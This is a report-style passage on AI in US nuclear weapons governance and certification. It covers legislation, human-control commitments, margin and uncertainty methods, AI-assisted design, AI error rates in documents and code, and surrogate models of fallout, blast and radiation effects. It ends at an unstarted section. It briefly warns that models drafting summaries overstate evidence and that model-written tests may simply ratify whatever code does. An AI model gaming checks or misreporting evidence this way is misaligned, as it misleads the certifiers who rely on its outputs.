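None of this was law as of the latest reports. Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, reported in July that the House had passed its version by 216 votes to 212. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version the same month in protest over the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*. By early December 2026 the two chambers were in the final stage of negotiations, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Anyone relying on the Senate committee's wording should check whether it was enacted.

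Within the Department of Defense, the main policy is Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that, as Liang notes, has lacked a clear definition. The Senate draft would make the phrase more specific, for example by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system record its target selection data and logic. These requirements suit a system that selects and attacks targets but are a poor fit for a classifier that only informs people, which the directive may not cover at all.

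The directive is also due to change, since President Trump ordered the department in June 2026 to rewrite it. Liang adds that in January Secretary Pete Hegseth had called for a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. A reviewer therefore cannot count on a vendor's terms of use to keep a commercial model out of nuclear work, so any limit would have to come from the government's own rules.

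Nuclear states have also made political commitments, but these are not certification rules. In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations, France, the United Kingdom and the United States said they would maintain human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on using nuclear weapons. This is broader than section 1638 because it covers actions that inform a decision, such as early warning. But as Shanahan notes, the paper does not mention AI. It also does not specify which actions are critical or how much involvement is enough. The State Department included similar language in a draft of its political declaration on military AI, but the final text does not mention nuclear weapons.

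China joined a narrower commitment in November 2024, when Presidents Xi Jinping and Biden met in Lima. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) describes the agreement as the same policy of positive human action that Congress was about to adopt. The agreement is not binding, and Shanahan considers the wider international consensus an agreement in principle rather than in practice.

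### Whether a human decision is enough

Some people involved in American policy treat the human decision as the main safeguard. The advocacy group Encode, which helped draft section 1638, writes in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while keeping final authorisation under human control. General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", and that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans".

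Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, agrees that people must make the decision but does not think this is enough. He argues that errors can spread from one system to another before they reach a leader, who may not know that AI contributed to the assessment. He also expects people to trust machines too readily in a crisis, when they are short of time and information. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and to map how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions.

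He argues from plausible mechanisms rather than a documented nuclear case. In September 2025, he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, though he thought indirect use was almost certain. He also accepts that AI could make early warning more reliable. Leaders can be misled without AI too, so a fair test would compare a proposed classifier with the analysts and software it would replace.

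The two sides are partly answering different questions. Requiring a human action is strong protection against software that starts a launch by itself, and the manual's rules on critical signals add technical checks. The human action protects much less against false information, because a person can act freely and still be wrong. How much less depends on the fourth step of the procedure. A commander with an hour and an independent sensor has a real chance of rejecting a bad warning, while one with five minutes and a single AI summary has very little. A sponsor who offers human control as a safeguard should specify what else the person will see, how long they will have, and what they can do if they disagree with the output.

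## Using AI to produce and check certification evidence

A certifier usually has more time to question an AI output than a commander in a crisis does, but needs evidence to check it against. For the central part of a warhead, such evidence is scarcer than in most engineering because the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992. The weapons laboratories already rely heavily on simulation and expert judgement, and an AI tool can add another step between the physical evidence and the conclusion.

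### Assessing warheads without explosive tests

Every year the directors of the three weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, write to the Secretary of Energy. According to the National Academies, each director judges whether the stockpile is safe, reliable and effective, and whether the country needs to resume nuclear testing in the following year to keep it so.

The evidence behind the letters differs between parts of the warhead. Sandia handles components outside the nuclear explosive package, the part that produces the nuclear explosion. The National Academies' *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU*, part of a 2009 review, notes that Sandia can test many of these components under many of the conditions they must withstand, but cannot test enough units of some to get firm statistics.

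Los Alamos and Livermore cannot run a full test of the explosive package. *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, explains that some parts of it cannot be tested outside a nuclear explosion, because everything happens at once, very quickly, and at extreme temperatures and pressures. The United States carried out about 1,000 nuclear tests before it stopped, but designed only a few to collect data on uncertainties about a particular part of the package.

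Physicists therefore simulate the explosion and compare the results with laboratory experiments and the records of old tests. Where they do not understand the physics well enough, they adjust parameters in the code until it reproduces those records. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* concludes that comparison with experiment is the only way to measure model error, the difference between a code's equations and nature. Even after a good comparison, estimating how wrong the code will be about an untested case takes expert judgement, because the numbers alone cannot show it.

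Since 2001 the laboratories have organised this evidence with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). Experts list the points at which a weapon could fail to perform as designed. For each one, they estimate the margin between expected performance and the failure threshold, and how wrong that estimate could be. QMU gives the people who certify warheads a common way to say where they are confident and where they are not, but it does not certify a warhead by itself.

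*Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005), a review by the JASON panel of scientific advisers, explains the idea with a petrol engine. If the spark is too weak, the fuel does not ignite. Once the spark is strong enough, the energy released hardly depends on the spark's strength. The review calls the steep change between these two conditions a cliff, and the margin is meant to keep the engine well away from it.

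Surrogate models have trouble with cliffs. A network trained on simulation results tends to interpolate smoothly between its training cases. If none of those cases is close to the cliff, the network may predict a gradual decline where the real engine would stop, making the margin look larger than it is.

### Adding a surrogate's error to the margin

In an invented example, a component must deliver at least 100 units of output, and engineers expect it to deliver 130, which leaves a margin of 30. Their combined uncertainty about the two figures is 15, so the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2.0.

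The engineers now want to know how the output changes with thousands of small variations in materials and dimensions. The full simulation is too slow for this, so they sensibly train a surrogate model to approximate it. In 2009 the National Academies found that the laboratories did not have the computing resources to sample such variations with high fidelity. But the surrogate differs from the full simulation by about 10 units, and the engineers have to account for that error.

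If the two errors are independent, the total uncertainty is √(15² + 10²), or about 18, and the ratio falls to about 1.7. If the engineers simply add the errors, the total is 25 and the ratio is 1.2. Eardley and colleagues describe the first method as customary for independent uncertainties and the second as more conservative. Partly correlated errors give a total between the two.

| Treatment of the surrogate's error | Total uncertainty | Ratio | Chance of falling below 100 units |
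|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate | 15 | 2.0 | 2.3% |
| Independent errors | 18.0 | 1.7 | 4.8% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 21.8 | 1.4 | 8.4% |
| Errors simply add | 25 | 1.2 | 11.5% |

The last column assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution and that each uncertainty is one standard deviation. On those assumptions, the calculated chance of failure is more than twice as high with one method as with the other, so the engineers should not choose between them out of habit.

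Two errors are independent if knowing one would tell the engineers nothing about the other. There is good reason to doubt that here, because the surrogate learned from the same simulation whose errors make up part of the original 15. The simulation and the surrogate are also both likely to be least accurate in unusual conditions, where there are few experiments to correct the simulation and few simulation runs to train the surrogate.

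To test for this, the engineers could run the full simulation for new cases in which they also have experimental results, then compare the surrogate's error with the simulation's error in each case. If the two errors tended to rise together, the engineers could not treat them as independent. With only a few experiments, they could not estimate the correlation well, and adding the errors would be safer. They should also check the direction of the surrogate's error. If the surrogate always overstates the output by 10 units, the error is a bias rather than a spread, so it reduces the margin to 20, and the ratio becomes 1.3.

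In 2006 GAO found that Los Alamos and Livermore were calculating and combining uncertainties in different ways. In the 2007 assessment, according to the National Academies, Los Alamos stated uncertainty as two standard deviations, while Livermore and Sandia used one. With a normal distribution, a margin-to-uncertainty ratio of 2.0 means a 2.3% chance of failure under the Livermore convention but only about 3 in 100,000 under the Los Alamos one. These findings are nearly twenty years old, and the laboratories were already working on common definitions at the time, but a reviewer who receives a ratio should still ask which convention it follows.

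The distribution matters just as much. Eardley and colleagues point out that if extreme errors are more common than a normal distribution predicts, the ratio must be much larger. Nuclear components provide too few data to determine the distribution, so experts estimate it from simulation and judgement. The percentages in the table would therefore be much less certain for a real warhead.

Unlike an ordinary manufacturing fault, an error in a surrogate also affects every weapon of a type, because engineers apply the same wrong answer to all of them. The National Academies compare two stockpiles that illustrate this difference. In the first, 90% of the devices work. In the second, which resembles the surrogate case, experts are 90% confident that every device works, but if they are wrong, none does. Using two devices raises the chance of at least one success to 99% in the first stockpile but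 leaves it at 90% in the second.

### Designing with AI

Improving one ratio can worsen another property of the design. The National Academies warn that a design change to increase the margin on yield could raise concerns about one-point safety, one of the numerical criteria. An AI optimiser given only the yield goal will not account for safety, so engineers have to build the safety requirements into the search and separately check the resulting designs against them.

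Livermore has published a test of a learned model in its civilian-facing fusion research, where experiments can check the model's predictions. Spears and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning*, combined simulations, earlier experiments and a neural network to estimate the chance that a laser experiment in December 2022 would ignite. The model rated ignition as more likely than not, and the experiment ignited. Making the prediction in advance was useful, but one success is weak evidence that the model's probabilities are right in general. The team could also run more experiments, which the assessors of a warhead cannot do.

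The NNSA has described one design project, Aires Tide, in more detail. It is a cone-shaped flight test vehicle, not a weapon, and it measures the heat and vibration a nuclear weapon would experience on the way to its target. Sandia Lab News' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* (2026) describes it as a concept demonstrator that the laboratories do not intend to produce. These details come from the NNSA and its laboratories, which have an interest in the project's success.

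The NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams (2026), gives the fullest account in *This Is Not Your Father’s Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*. The laboratories licensed a frontier commercial AI model, with safeguards configured for national security work. A team from industry spent most of a year at Los Alamos installing it on Venado, a classified supercomputer with no connection to outside networks.

Laboratory engineers then gave the computer specifications for the vehicle and its payloads, and it produced thousands of initial options. Simulations on El Capitan, Livermore's supercomputer, narrowed these down. The engineers and the model refined the remaining designs over several rounds. Williams explains in War on the Rocks that people then chose the final design and confirmed that it met the original requirements. According to Sandia Lab News, AI tools helped design the internal shape and structure,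 including the positions of sensors and power connections, and improve the vehicle's resistance to heat and stress.

The laboratories printed the 11-foot body from a nickel alloy in seven nested pieces, in less than six days. In May 2026 they ran two drop tests from 32,000 feet over Utah. NNSA (2026) called both successful but did not give the criteria. According to Sandia, the 19 May test used a half-scale version of the vehicle, released from a balloon.

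The NNSA claims that Aires Tide was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than it would have been with traditional manufacturing. Sandia also says it was 15 times cheaper, but gives a development time of five months instead of about two years, which is closer to five times faster. Williams estimates a saving of perhaps tenfold per flight test, compared with $1–2 million for an ordinary test vehicle. These figures may measure different things, and the NNSA's announcement gives no breakdown.

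The five months ran from October 2025 to March 2026, so they exclude the May drop tests and presumably most of the work of installing the model. Aerospace Testing International nevertheless reported that engineers had designed, built and flight-tested the vehicle in five months. It is also impossible to say how much of the saving came from AI, because the laboratories introduced 3D printing at the same time and Sandia attributes much of the saving to printing the pieces simultaneously.

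The division of labour is more relevant to certification than the speed. The model generated candidate designs, but the evidence that the chosen one works comes from simulations, engineers' checks and flights. If those checks are sound, it matters little that the design came from a model.

But using simulation to choose the best of thousands of options tends to overstate the winner's margin. Suppose 1,000 designs all have a true margin of 30 units, and the simulation's error for each is independent, with a standard deviation of 10. The design with the best result will appear to have a margin of about 62 because its error happened to be the most favorable. This effect grows as the model proposes more options. Engineers can correct for it by retesting the winner with a method not used in the selection, such as a physical test. This was fairly cheap for Aires Tide, but the only full test of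 an explosive package is a nuclear test, which the country no longer conducts.

### Documents and code

Most certification work is reading, writing and checking documents and software, and organisations are already starting to use AI for it. In FedScoop's *Nuclear agency’s top IT official says AI gains will lead to workforce*, James Wolff, the NNSA's chief information officer, says AI is making the agency's work better and faster. The NNSA uses it to synchronise data across tools, find clusters in data, generate analysis and take over some emergency operations work. The article gives no error rates. The rates below date from 2025 and come from science publishing, commercial software and benchmarks, none of them nuclear. Developers have since replaced the models involved, so the figures are more useful for identifying kinds of error than for estimating how often current models make them.

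Tracing requirements is perhaps the most natural task for a language model, which can propose links between requirements and tests in minutes. An engineer can easily check a link that the model reports as missing by looking for the test. It is harder to notice when the model has matched a requirement to a test that does not really cover it. Suppose an engineer picks 60 of 400 reported links at random and finds nothing wrong. At 95% confidence, up to about 5% of the links could still be bad, leaving some 20 requirements without a proper test. A sample may be enough for an internal draft, but for critical software someone has to read every pair.

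Reports drafted by AI can overstate the evidence. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Summaries by several of the models overstated the original in 26% to 73% of cases, even when the researchers asked for accuracy. The models' summaries were also nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain broad generalisations. In a certification report, "no failures among 12 units at −20°C" might become "the unit operates reliably in the cold". That wording seems reasonable, so a reviewer without the test record to hand would probably accept it.

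AI tools that look for defects can produce many false alarms. The security company Semgrep ran two AI coding agents on 11 open-source web applications (*Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex*, 2025). Only 14% of one agent's reports and 18% of the other's were real vulnerabilities, and repeated runs on the same code gave different results. Engineers can examine and discard false alarms, so such a tool may still be worth using if it finds a few defects that others missed. A run that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, especially if another run might have found a defect.

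The check may also not be independent if the checkers examine the code with the same commercial model that the developer used to write it. The developer and the checkers may then overlook the same mistake, even if the checkers obtained their copy of the model separately.

Models can write tests as well. In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, Foster and colleagues (2025) had a language model insert faults into the company's software and then write tests to catch them. Engineers accepted 73% of the tests. The inserted faults help check the tests, because a test that still passes when the fault is present is inadequate. But a model that writes tests by reading the code may produce tests that treat whatever the code does as correct. Certifiers should take the expected result of each test from the requirement and use the model only for the mechanical work.

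Machine-checked proofs come closest to solving the problem of unreliable AI output. A mathematician or a model writes a proof that a program meets a formal specification, and a small conventional program called a proof checker examines each step. The checker rejects an invalid proof however convincing it looks. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write programs together with such proofs. The models succeeded on 27% of tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 82% in a third. The failures waste time but do little harm to safety, because the checker detects them.

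An error in the specification is a greater danger. The bomber's navigation program described earlier was required to keep its position marked invalid after a restart until it had fresh readings from both sources. If a model writes "either" instead of "both" in the formal version, the program can satisfy the specification and still be unsafe. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan, He and colleagues, 2025) found that the best model tested wrote a sound and complete specification only about half the time. The proof checker cannot detect this kind of error, so a person who understands the requirement has to read the specification. That person should also check the list of assumptions, because a proof can be valid simply because someone assumed the difficult part instead of proving it.

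### When an AI output counts as evidence

An AI output should count as evidence only after a qualified method has checked it. A method is qualified for a job if there is good evidence, independent of the AI model, of how often it misses the errors that matter for that job. A proof checker is qualified to check the steps of a proof, but not whether the specification is right. The full simulation is qualified to check a surrogate model, but only within the range where experiments support the simulation. A second language model is not qualified merely because it agrees with the first.

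Expert review is the most common method, and it needs qualification too, though people often assume otherwise. A programme office could measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting some. If it hides 20 known mistakes in a set of AI-written reports and the reviewers find 15, they are likely to miss about a quarter of similar mistakes. The office should repeat the test from time to time, since reviewers may become less careful after reading many good drafts.

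The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent federal agency that oversees safety at the Department of Energy's defence nuclear sites, has adopted a similar position. Its directive, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), requires qualified staff to independently evaluate every output of generative AI before it informs any of the board's activities. Such output may never be the sole or primary basis for an action. Staff must read the source of any citation they take from an AI output, and may not put classified information into any AI application on the board's system. The board's published copy of the directive gives an approval date of 29 January 2026, but ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB enters brave new world of generative AI for safety* (2026) dates it to 29 December 2025.

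The directive covers work that is new to the board. DNFSB's *AI Use Case Annual Inventory* (2025) reported no AI uses in November 2025. The directive binds only the board's staff and others with access to its systems. It does not apply to the laboratories that assess warheads, and the board does not certify weapons. The directive is useful to a certifier mainly as a model of wording, although it does not specify what a reviewer has to do for an evaluation to be independent.

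The Department of Energy's wider policy, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is looser. It requires users to check outputs in proportion to the risk and the intended use. It does not cover generative AI that is a component of a national security system, and it leaves contractors under existing rules. Contractors run the weapons laboratories, so a reviewer cannot assume that the policy governed the AI work behind an assessment and should ask which rules did.

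### Where no independent check exists

The rule is easy to apply to a program or a test vehicle but harder to apply to a claim that something is absent. Suppose a model searches fifty years of maintenance records and reports no earlier case of a certain crack. Confirming this fully would mean repeating the search by hand, which is the work the model was supposed to save. The office can plant known cases in the archive and see whether the model finds them, or have people read a random sample of records. The result then counts as evidence with a stated miss rate, which is weaker than proof that no such crack has occurred.

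The hardest case is a prediction about the explosive package in a condition that no past test covered. Running the full simulation can show that a surrogate matches the code, but not that the code is right. Under the rule, the surrogate's answer can be no better supported than the simulation's, and it also carries the surrogate's own error. A model trained directly on old test results may have no simulation it can be fairly compared with. Such a prediction could help the laboratory choose its next experiment or justify widening an uncertainty, but it should not be used to justify narrowing one.

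Someone might object that a model should not have to meet a standard that an experienced designer does not, because the laboratories already accept expert judgement in these conditions. The National Academies found that QMU depended on such judgement and would continue to for the foreseeable future.

The objection has some force. A designer can explain the reasoning, colleagues can challenge it, and the designer has to answer for the result, but none of this is an experiment. A fairer comparison would be to withhold the results of some old tests, ask designers and a model to predict them, and see which came closer. The designers would have to be unfamiliar with the results, and the developer would have to keep those results out of the model's training data. If the model did consistently better, it would be hard to justify ignoring it. Even then, its record would apply only to conditions like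 those in the old tests, which may not include the ageing or new materials that the laboratory is worried about.

The rule should also be stricter about reassurance than about warnings. An unverified output that suggests a defect is enough reason to investigate, since the investigation can settle whether the defect is real. But an unverified output that shows no defects is no reason to stop looking, because a false reassurance may never be investigated.

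All of this depends on people who can do the checking. In 2006 GAO was already concerned that experienced designers were retiring, and no new designer has learned from an explosive test since 1992. At the event FedScoop covered, Wolff said AI would probably let the NNSA reduce the number of people who support its mission. If those cuts include the engineers who check AI outputs, the agency will have fewer people who can spot errors in a growing number of outputs.

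## Using AI to assess nuclear effects on equipment and people

Engineers also use simulation to estimate what a nuclear explosion would do to equipment and people. A military department needs to know whether a radio or a generator would keep working, and emergency planners need to know where people should shelter. Blast is a pressure wave that damages buildings. Heat burns people and starts fires. Initial radiation is a burst of neutrons and gamma rays. The electromagnetic pulse is a brief field that drives currents into cables and electronics. Fallout is radioactive material that settles over hours or days.

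Much of the US military interest in this work comes from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), whose fiscal 2025 budget request lists nuclear surety and mission assurance among its core functions. The Defense Science Board's *The Nuclear Weapons Effects National Enterprise* (2010) had already treated the survival of critical systems as part of mission assurance, and recommended rebuilding critical capabilities in the field.

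### From source to response

An assessment has three steps. For a hospital's backup generator, an analyst first describes the source, meaning the energy, radiation and debris that the explosion releases. The analyst then describes the environment at the hospital, such as the pressure on the walls, the current in the power cable and the dose rate on the roof. Finally, the analyst assesses the response, including whether the generator's control unit restarts and whether a technician can reach it without receiving too high a dose.

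A surrogate model can replace a slow simulation in the second or third step, but it adds its own error to the others. If each step is uncertain by a factor of two and the errors are independent, the result is uncertain by a factor of about 3.3. Adding a surrogate with a 5% error barely changes that figure. If all three steps are off by a factor of two in the same direction, the result is off by a factor of about eight, with or without the surrogate.

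The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a study for Congress, found that uncertainty accumulates in this way from the explosion through fires and smoke to the effects on society. A sponsor who reports only how closely a surrogate matches its parent simulation therefore leaves out most of the uncertainty. The surrogate's speed lets analysts explore uncertainties they would otherwise omit. For fallout, the most obvious of these is the weather.

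### Fallout

Emergency codes are slow when planners need to run many cases. Large batches of runs with one such code, JRODOS, take years of processor time (Murat, 2026, *A Deep Learning Surrogate Model for Rapid Prediction of Atmospheric Radioisotope Dispersion*).

Livermore researchers ran about 1,200 versions of the weather for two hypothetical releases. *Machine Learning Emulation of Spatial Deposition from a Multi-Physics Ensemble* (Gunawardena, Pallotta and colleagues, 2021) describes one as an industrial accident and the other as the cloud from a nuclear detonation. According to Lucas, in *Probabilistic Predictions and Uncertainty Estimation for Radiological and Nuclear Effects Modeling*, a model trained on less than a tenth of the runs could predict how much material reached the ground and where. Lucas calls the predictions quick and accurate but gives no figures for error or speed-up.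 The main user is the laboratory's centre for atmospheric emergencies, and Lucas says the work could also support DTRA's missions.

The Livermore method fits simple regressions to each square of the map. A reviewer can inspect a regression much more easily than a neural network, but fitting each square separately may produce a patchy map.

*Uncertainty assessment in satellite-based greenhouse gas emissions estimates using emulated atmospheric transport* (2025) reports a clearer speed-up. Its learned model took 0.75 seconds to do what a conventional simulation did in about 20 minutes, which the study counts as roughly 1,000 times faster. The researchers trained four versions of the model. Errors, and disagreements between the versions, were most apparent at the edges of the predicted pattern, and uncertainty was higher over the Andes than over flatter country. Errors at the edges may matter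 little for a regional total of emissions, but officials in a fallout emergency would use the edges to decide which streets to evacuate. A low average error could therefore hide poor performance where they most need accuracy.

Training data can limit what a surrogate learns. Neural networks need many examples, and detailed simulations of air moving between buildings take a lot of computation. *Rapid Parameter Inference with Uncertainty Quantification for a Radiological Plume Source Identification* (2025) therefore trained its network on an analytic formula for how material spreads, which takes little computation. This is a sensible way to develop a method, but a network trained like this cannot learn about airflow that the formula omits.

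Even the detailed codes contain shortcuts. McGuffin, Lucas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predictive modeling of atmospheric nuclear fallout microphysics* that current fallout models prescribe particle sizes wholly or partly from past observations instead of calculating them from first principles. Large particles fall early and small ones travel farther, so a model with the wrong size distribution will predict contamination in the wrong place, and a surrogate trained on that model will reproduce the error.

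Response teams soon start taking measurements, so planners need to rely on prediction only briefly. Berkeley Lab's *Fast machine learning enabled uncertainty quantification for radiological mapping* (2026) describes a fast method that reconstructs a contamination map from detector readings and estimates the uncertainty in each part. Conventional reconstruction usually gives a single best map. Response teams can use the uncertainty estimates to decide where to measure next, and new readings can reveal an error in the earlier forecast.

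### Blast

A blast formula based on distance works poorly in a city. *Deep learning-based reduced-order methods for fast transient dynamics* (2022) explains that a rigid wall reflects the blast wave and raises its pressure, buildings shield the area behind them, and a channel can keep the pressure high over a much longer distance. Simulating these effects takes time, so blast is a natural use for surrogate models.

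Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Surrogate Model for Robust and Generalizable Long-Term Blast Wave Prediction*, trained a neural network on simulated conventional explosions in an area 64 metres square. For one experiment they generated 50 random layouts of 6 to 15 buildings and withheld a tenth of them for testing. The network takes ten successive snapshots of pressure, predicts the next one, and feeds its own predictions back in for 280 steps. On a new layout its average error was 1.93%. It ran in about 13 seconds, about 189 times faster than the simulation, which took 40 minutes.

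These are good results, but the timing covers only the 280 predicted steps. If an engineer has to simulate the first ten snapshots, at 8.6 seconds each, the speedup falls to about 25 times.

The error also appears to be a percentage of total pressure, which includes normal air pressure. If so, 2% is about 2 kilopascals. The study's damage scale is based on excess pressure and starts at a little over 6 kilopascals above normal, so the error could be a third of the excess pressure near the limit of minor damage.

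The third issue is the range of charge sizes. In another experiment the charges ran from 50 to 490 kilograms in steps of 10. At 490 kilograms the average error was 4.13% and the largest was 12.37%. The researchers describe this as a test outside the training distribution, but the heaviest training charge can only have been slightly lighter. One kiloton is a million kilograms of TNT, about 2,000 times the largest charge in the study. Jing and colleagues note that an earlier network lost accuracy sharply when its developers moved from small-scale training data to real explosions. Their own results are not evidence about nuclear blast, and they do not claim otherwise.

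### Electronics

Ionising radiation releases charge inside a semiconductor and drives unwanted currents through it. *Learning Compact Physics-Aware Delayed Photocurrent Models Using Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (Hanson, Bochev and Paskaleva, 2020) lists the possible results as a brief interruption, loss of stored memory, or burnout of the whole system. Engineers want to know how a complete circuit will respond, but a detailed physics model of every component is too slow.

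Hanson and colleagues, two of whom worked at Sandia, used machine learning to build a small model of one semiconductor junction. They divided the junction into 1,024 elements, simulated the charge inside it under a radiation pulse, and used an algorithm to find the few patterns that explained most of the change in charge over time. Six patterns were enough to reproduce the simulated current closely under a different pulse. The model's small size is useful because it lets engineers include the model in a much larger circuit simulation.

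Models that used more patterns usually matched the training pulse better but were often unstable over longer periods. A sponsor who keeps improving the training score may therefore be making the model worse. The researchers also had to train a separate model for each electric field strength, so anyone reusing one has to confirm that the field in the new circuit matches.

Training on simulation made sense because laboratory instruments can measure the current at a device's terminals but not the charge inside. Terminal measurements can still be used to test a model. In *Development, Demonstration, and Validation of Data-driven Compact Diode Models for Circuit Simulation* (2020), researchers used learned models of diodes to predict how a simple circuit would behave, then built the circuit and measured it. They tested only ordinary electrical behaviour. Repeating the test under radiation would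 be harder, but a laboratory can irradiate a component. Predictions about a contaminated city cannot be tested this way, because a laboratory cannot recreate one.

### When the only check is another simulation

The United States has not tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1962. Measurements from that period were taken in particular places and weather, with the instruments of the time. The National Academies found that current models of weapon effects rely on existing empirical data and oversimplified physics. They recommend developing and validating three-dimensional models that can handle cities and uneven ground.

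Researchers often have to compare a surrogate with a physics code rather than with experimental data. Fernández-Godino, Lucas and colleagues report that the time resolution of their experimental data limited direct validation of a learned model of gas spreading through the air, so they relied on its close agreement with a physics code that others had validated. As with warhead simulations, such agreement is good evidence only in conditions where experiments support the code.

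Small experiments can fill part of the gap. Scientists can irradiate nuclear material in a research reactor to study how fallout particles form, but according to an article in Innovation News Network, no such experiment reproduces all the physical conditions of a nuclear explosion. This makes it difficult to measure a fallout model's error with them. Scientists can more easily estimate how much the model's result changes when they vary poorly known inputs, and they hope the resulting range contains the true answer.

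Old measurements are still useful. *Reconstruction of fallout deposition from U.S. atmospheric nuclear tests* (2023) combined a modern transport code with reconstructed historical weather and used data from sites where officials had collected fallout on sticky film. Fallout reached 45 or 46 states in each of ten runs with slightly different weather, but the correlation between the maps from two runs could be as low as 0.41. Deposition near the explosion was especially sensitive to local weather in the first few hours. Agreement between runs at the national scale is therefore little help to planners who need to estimate fallout within a particular city.

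The National Academies also recommend projects in which several groups run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists have done for years. If the models disagree, at least some of them are wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret because several codes may rely on data from the same old tests. A surrogate trained on one of these codes should not count as an additional model.

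Contractors already use machine-learning models to assess nuclear effects. Jay Kerwin, a scientist at the defence contractor Applied Research Associates, says in the company's *Q-and-A* that it uses them in place of databases that interpolate between stored simulations of nuclear environments. He accepts that anyone who uses a model they cannot inspect must rigorously verify its conclusions. He considers the risk of a disastrous error low if developers train and verify the model and then leave it unchanged, and somewhat higher if they keep training it in use. The company has an interest in this assessment and publishes no error rates with it. The earlier verification of an unchanged model still applies, but only to the conditions that were tested.

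### Uncertainty bounds outside the training range

An example shows how a carefully measured error bound can fail. Under a standard planning rule, the dose rate from fallout drops about tenfold each time the hours since the explosion increase sevenfold. Suppose the true rate follows this rule and is 1,000 units after one hour. An analyst has data only from 24 to 48 hours and fits an exponential curve, which is the right shape for a single radioactive isotope. Fallout is a mixture of many isotopes, but over those 24 hours the curve is never wrong by more than 4%, so the analyst reports a bound of ±4%.

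| Hours after the explosion | True dose rate | Estimate from the fitted curve | Within ±4%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 435 | 46 | No, more than 9 times too low |
| 24 | 22.1 | 21.3 | Yes |
| 36 | 13.6 | 14.0 | Yes |
| 48 | 9.6 | 9.3 | Yes |
| 168 | 2.1 | 0.14 | No, about 15 times too low |

More data from the second day would not reveal the problem, because the curve already fits that day well. An official who used the estimate for the end of the first week could send people home too early. The official would get no warning unless the analyst had recorded the range of the data and the software refused to estimate beyond it.

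Some common methods of estimating uncertainty miss the surrogate's own error. Running a surrogate thousands of times with different inputs and reporting the spread of results measures only the uncertainty about the inputs. Training several models and comparing them is better, and in the greenhouse gas study the models disagreed most where errors were largest. But if every model in the table's example were an exponential, they would all give nearly the same wrong answer.

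*SMRS* (2025) proposes a common reporting standard for surrogate models, including how developers chose the training cases, judged quality and estimated uncertainty. For a safety decision, the analyst should also report each input's minimum and maximum in the training data and any missing combinations of inputs, then run the full simulation just outside those limits to see how quickly the surrogate's error grows.

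### How radiation affects the computers that run AI

Radiation can also corrupt the computer that runs a model. Neutrons from cosmic rays constantly reach the ground, and occasionally one changes a stored bit or disturbs a calculation. The damage depends on which bit is affected. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in the usual 32-bit format, flipping its least significant bit changes it by less than one ten-millionth, but flipping the most significant bit of its exponent turns it into a 39-digit number. The program may crash, which operators will notice, or it may keep running and give a wrong answer.

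Researchers measure these errors by putting processors in a neutron beam. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) used beams 10,000 to 10 million times as intense as the natural flow at sea level. The researchers counted the errors, divided by the number of neutrons, and multiplied by the natural rate, about 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour in New York. They warn that their error bars are wide because they tested one graphics processor for little more than fifteen hours.

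Suppose, for illustration, that a beam test equivalent to 1,600 years of natural exposure produces 16 errors. The best estimate is one error per processor every 100 years, with a 95% range of about 60 to 175 years. At the best estimate, a single office computer will probably never have such an error, but a cluster of 5,000 processors would have about one a week.

*Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports beam experiments that covered much more exposure, equal to over 380,000 years of ordinary operation. The researchers ran neural networks on two generations of graphics processor, using 32-bit and 16-bit numbers, and measured how well error-correcting memory protected the results. Such memory can repair a flipped bit in storage but not a wrong result from the arithmetic circuits.

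The researchers also compared the beam results with fault injection, in which software deliberately corrupts a calculation. Fault injection is cheaper than beam testing and shows how an error spreads through the network, but engineers must choose which kind of fault to insert. The standard choice is a single flipped bit. The researchers added faults that corrupt several parallel calculations at once, because a particle can disturb circuits that many calculations share. A supplier who reports only single-bit tests may therefore be missing an important kind of failure.

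None of these rates applies to a nuclear explosion. A cosmic-ray neutron usually disturbs one place in one chip, whereas a pulse of radiation can drive unwanted current through every junction at once. A processor that performs very well in a neutron beam could still lose the contents of its memory or burn out in such a pulse. A sponsor needs tests of the actual hardware in a pulsed radiation facility, with the neural network running, to claim that the processor would survive.

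If the computer restarts after a pulse, the operators still need to know whether the model is intact. They can compare its weights with a protected copy to find any that changed. They can also run stored inputs whose correct outputs they already know, which can also reveal a damaged arithmetic circuit if the test uses that circuit.

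## Using AI to keep nuclear command and support systems running

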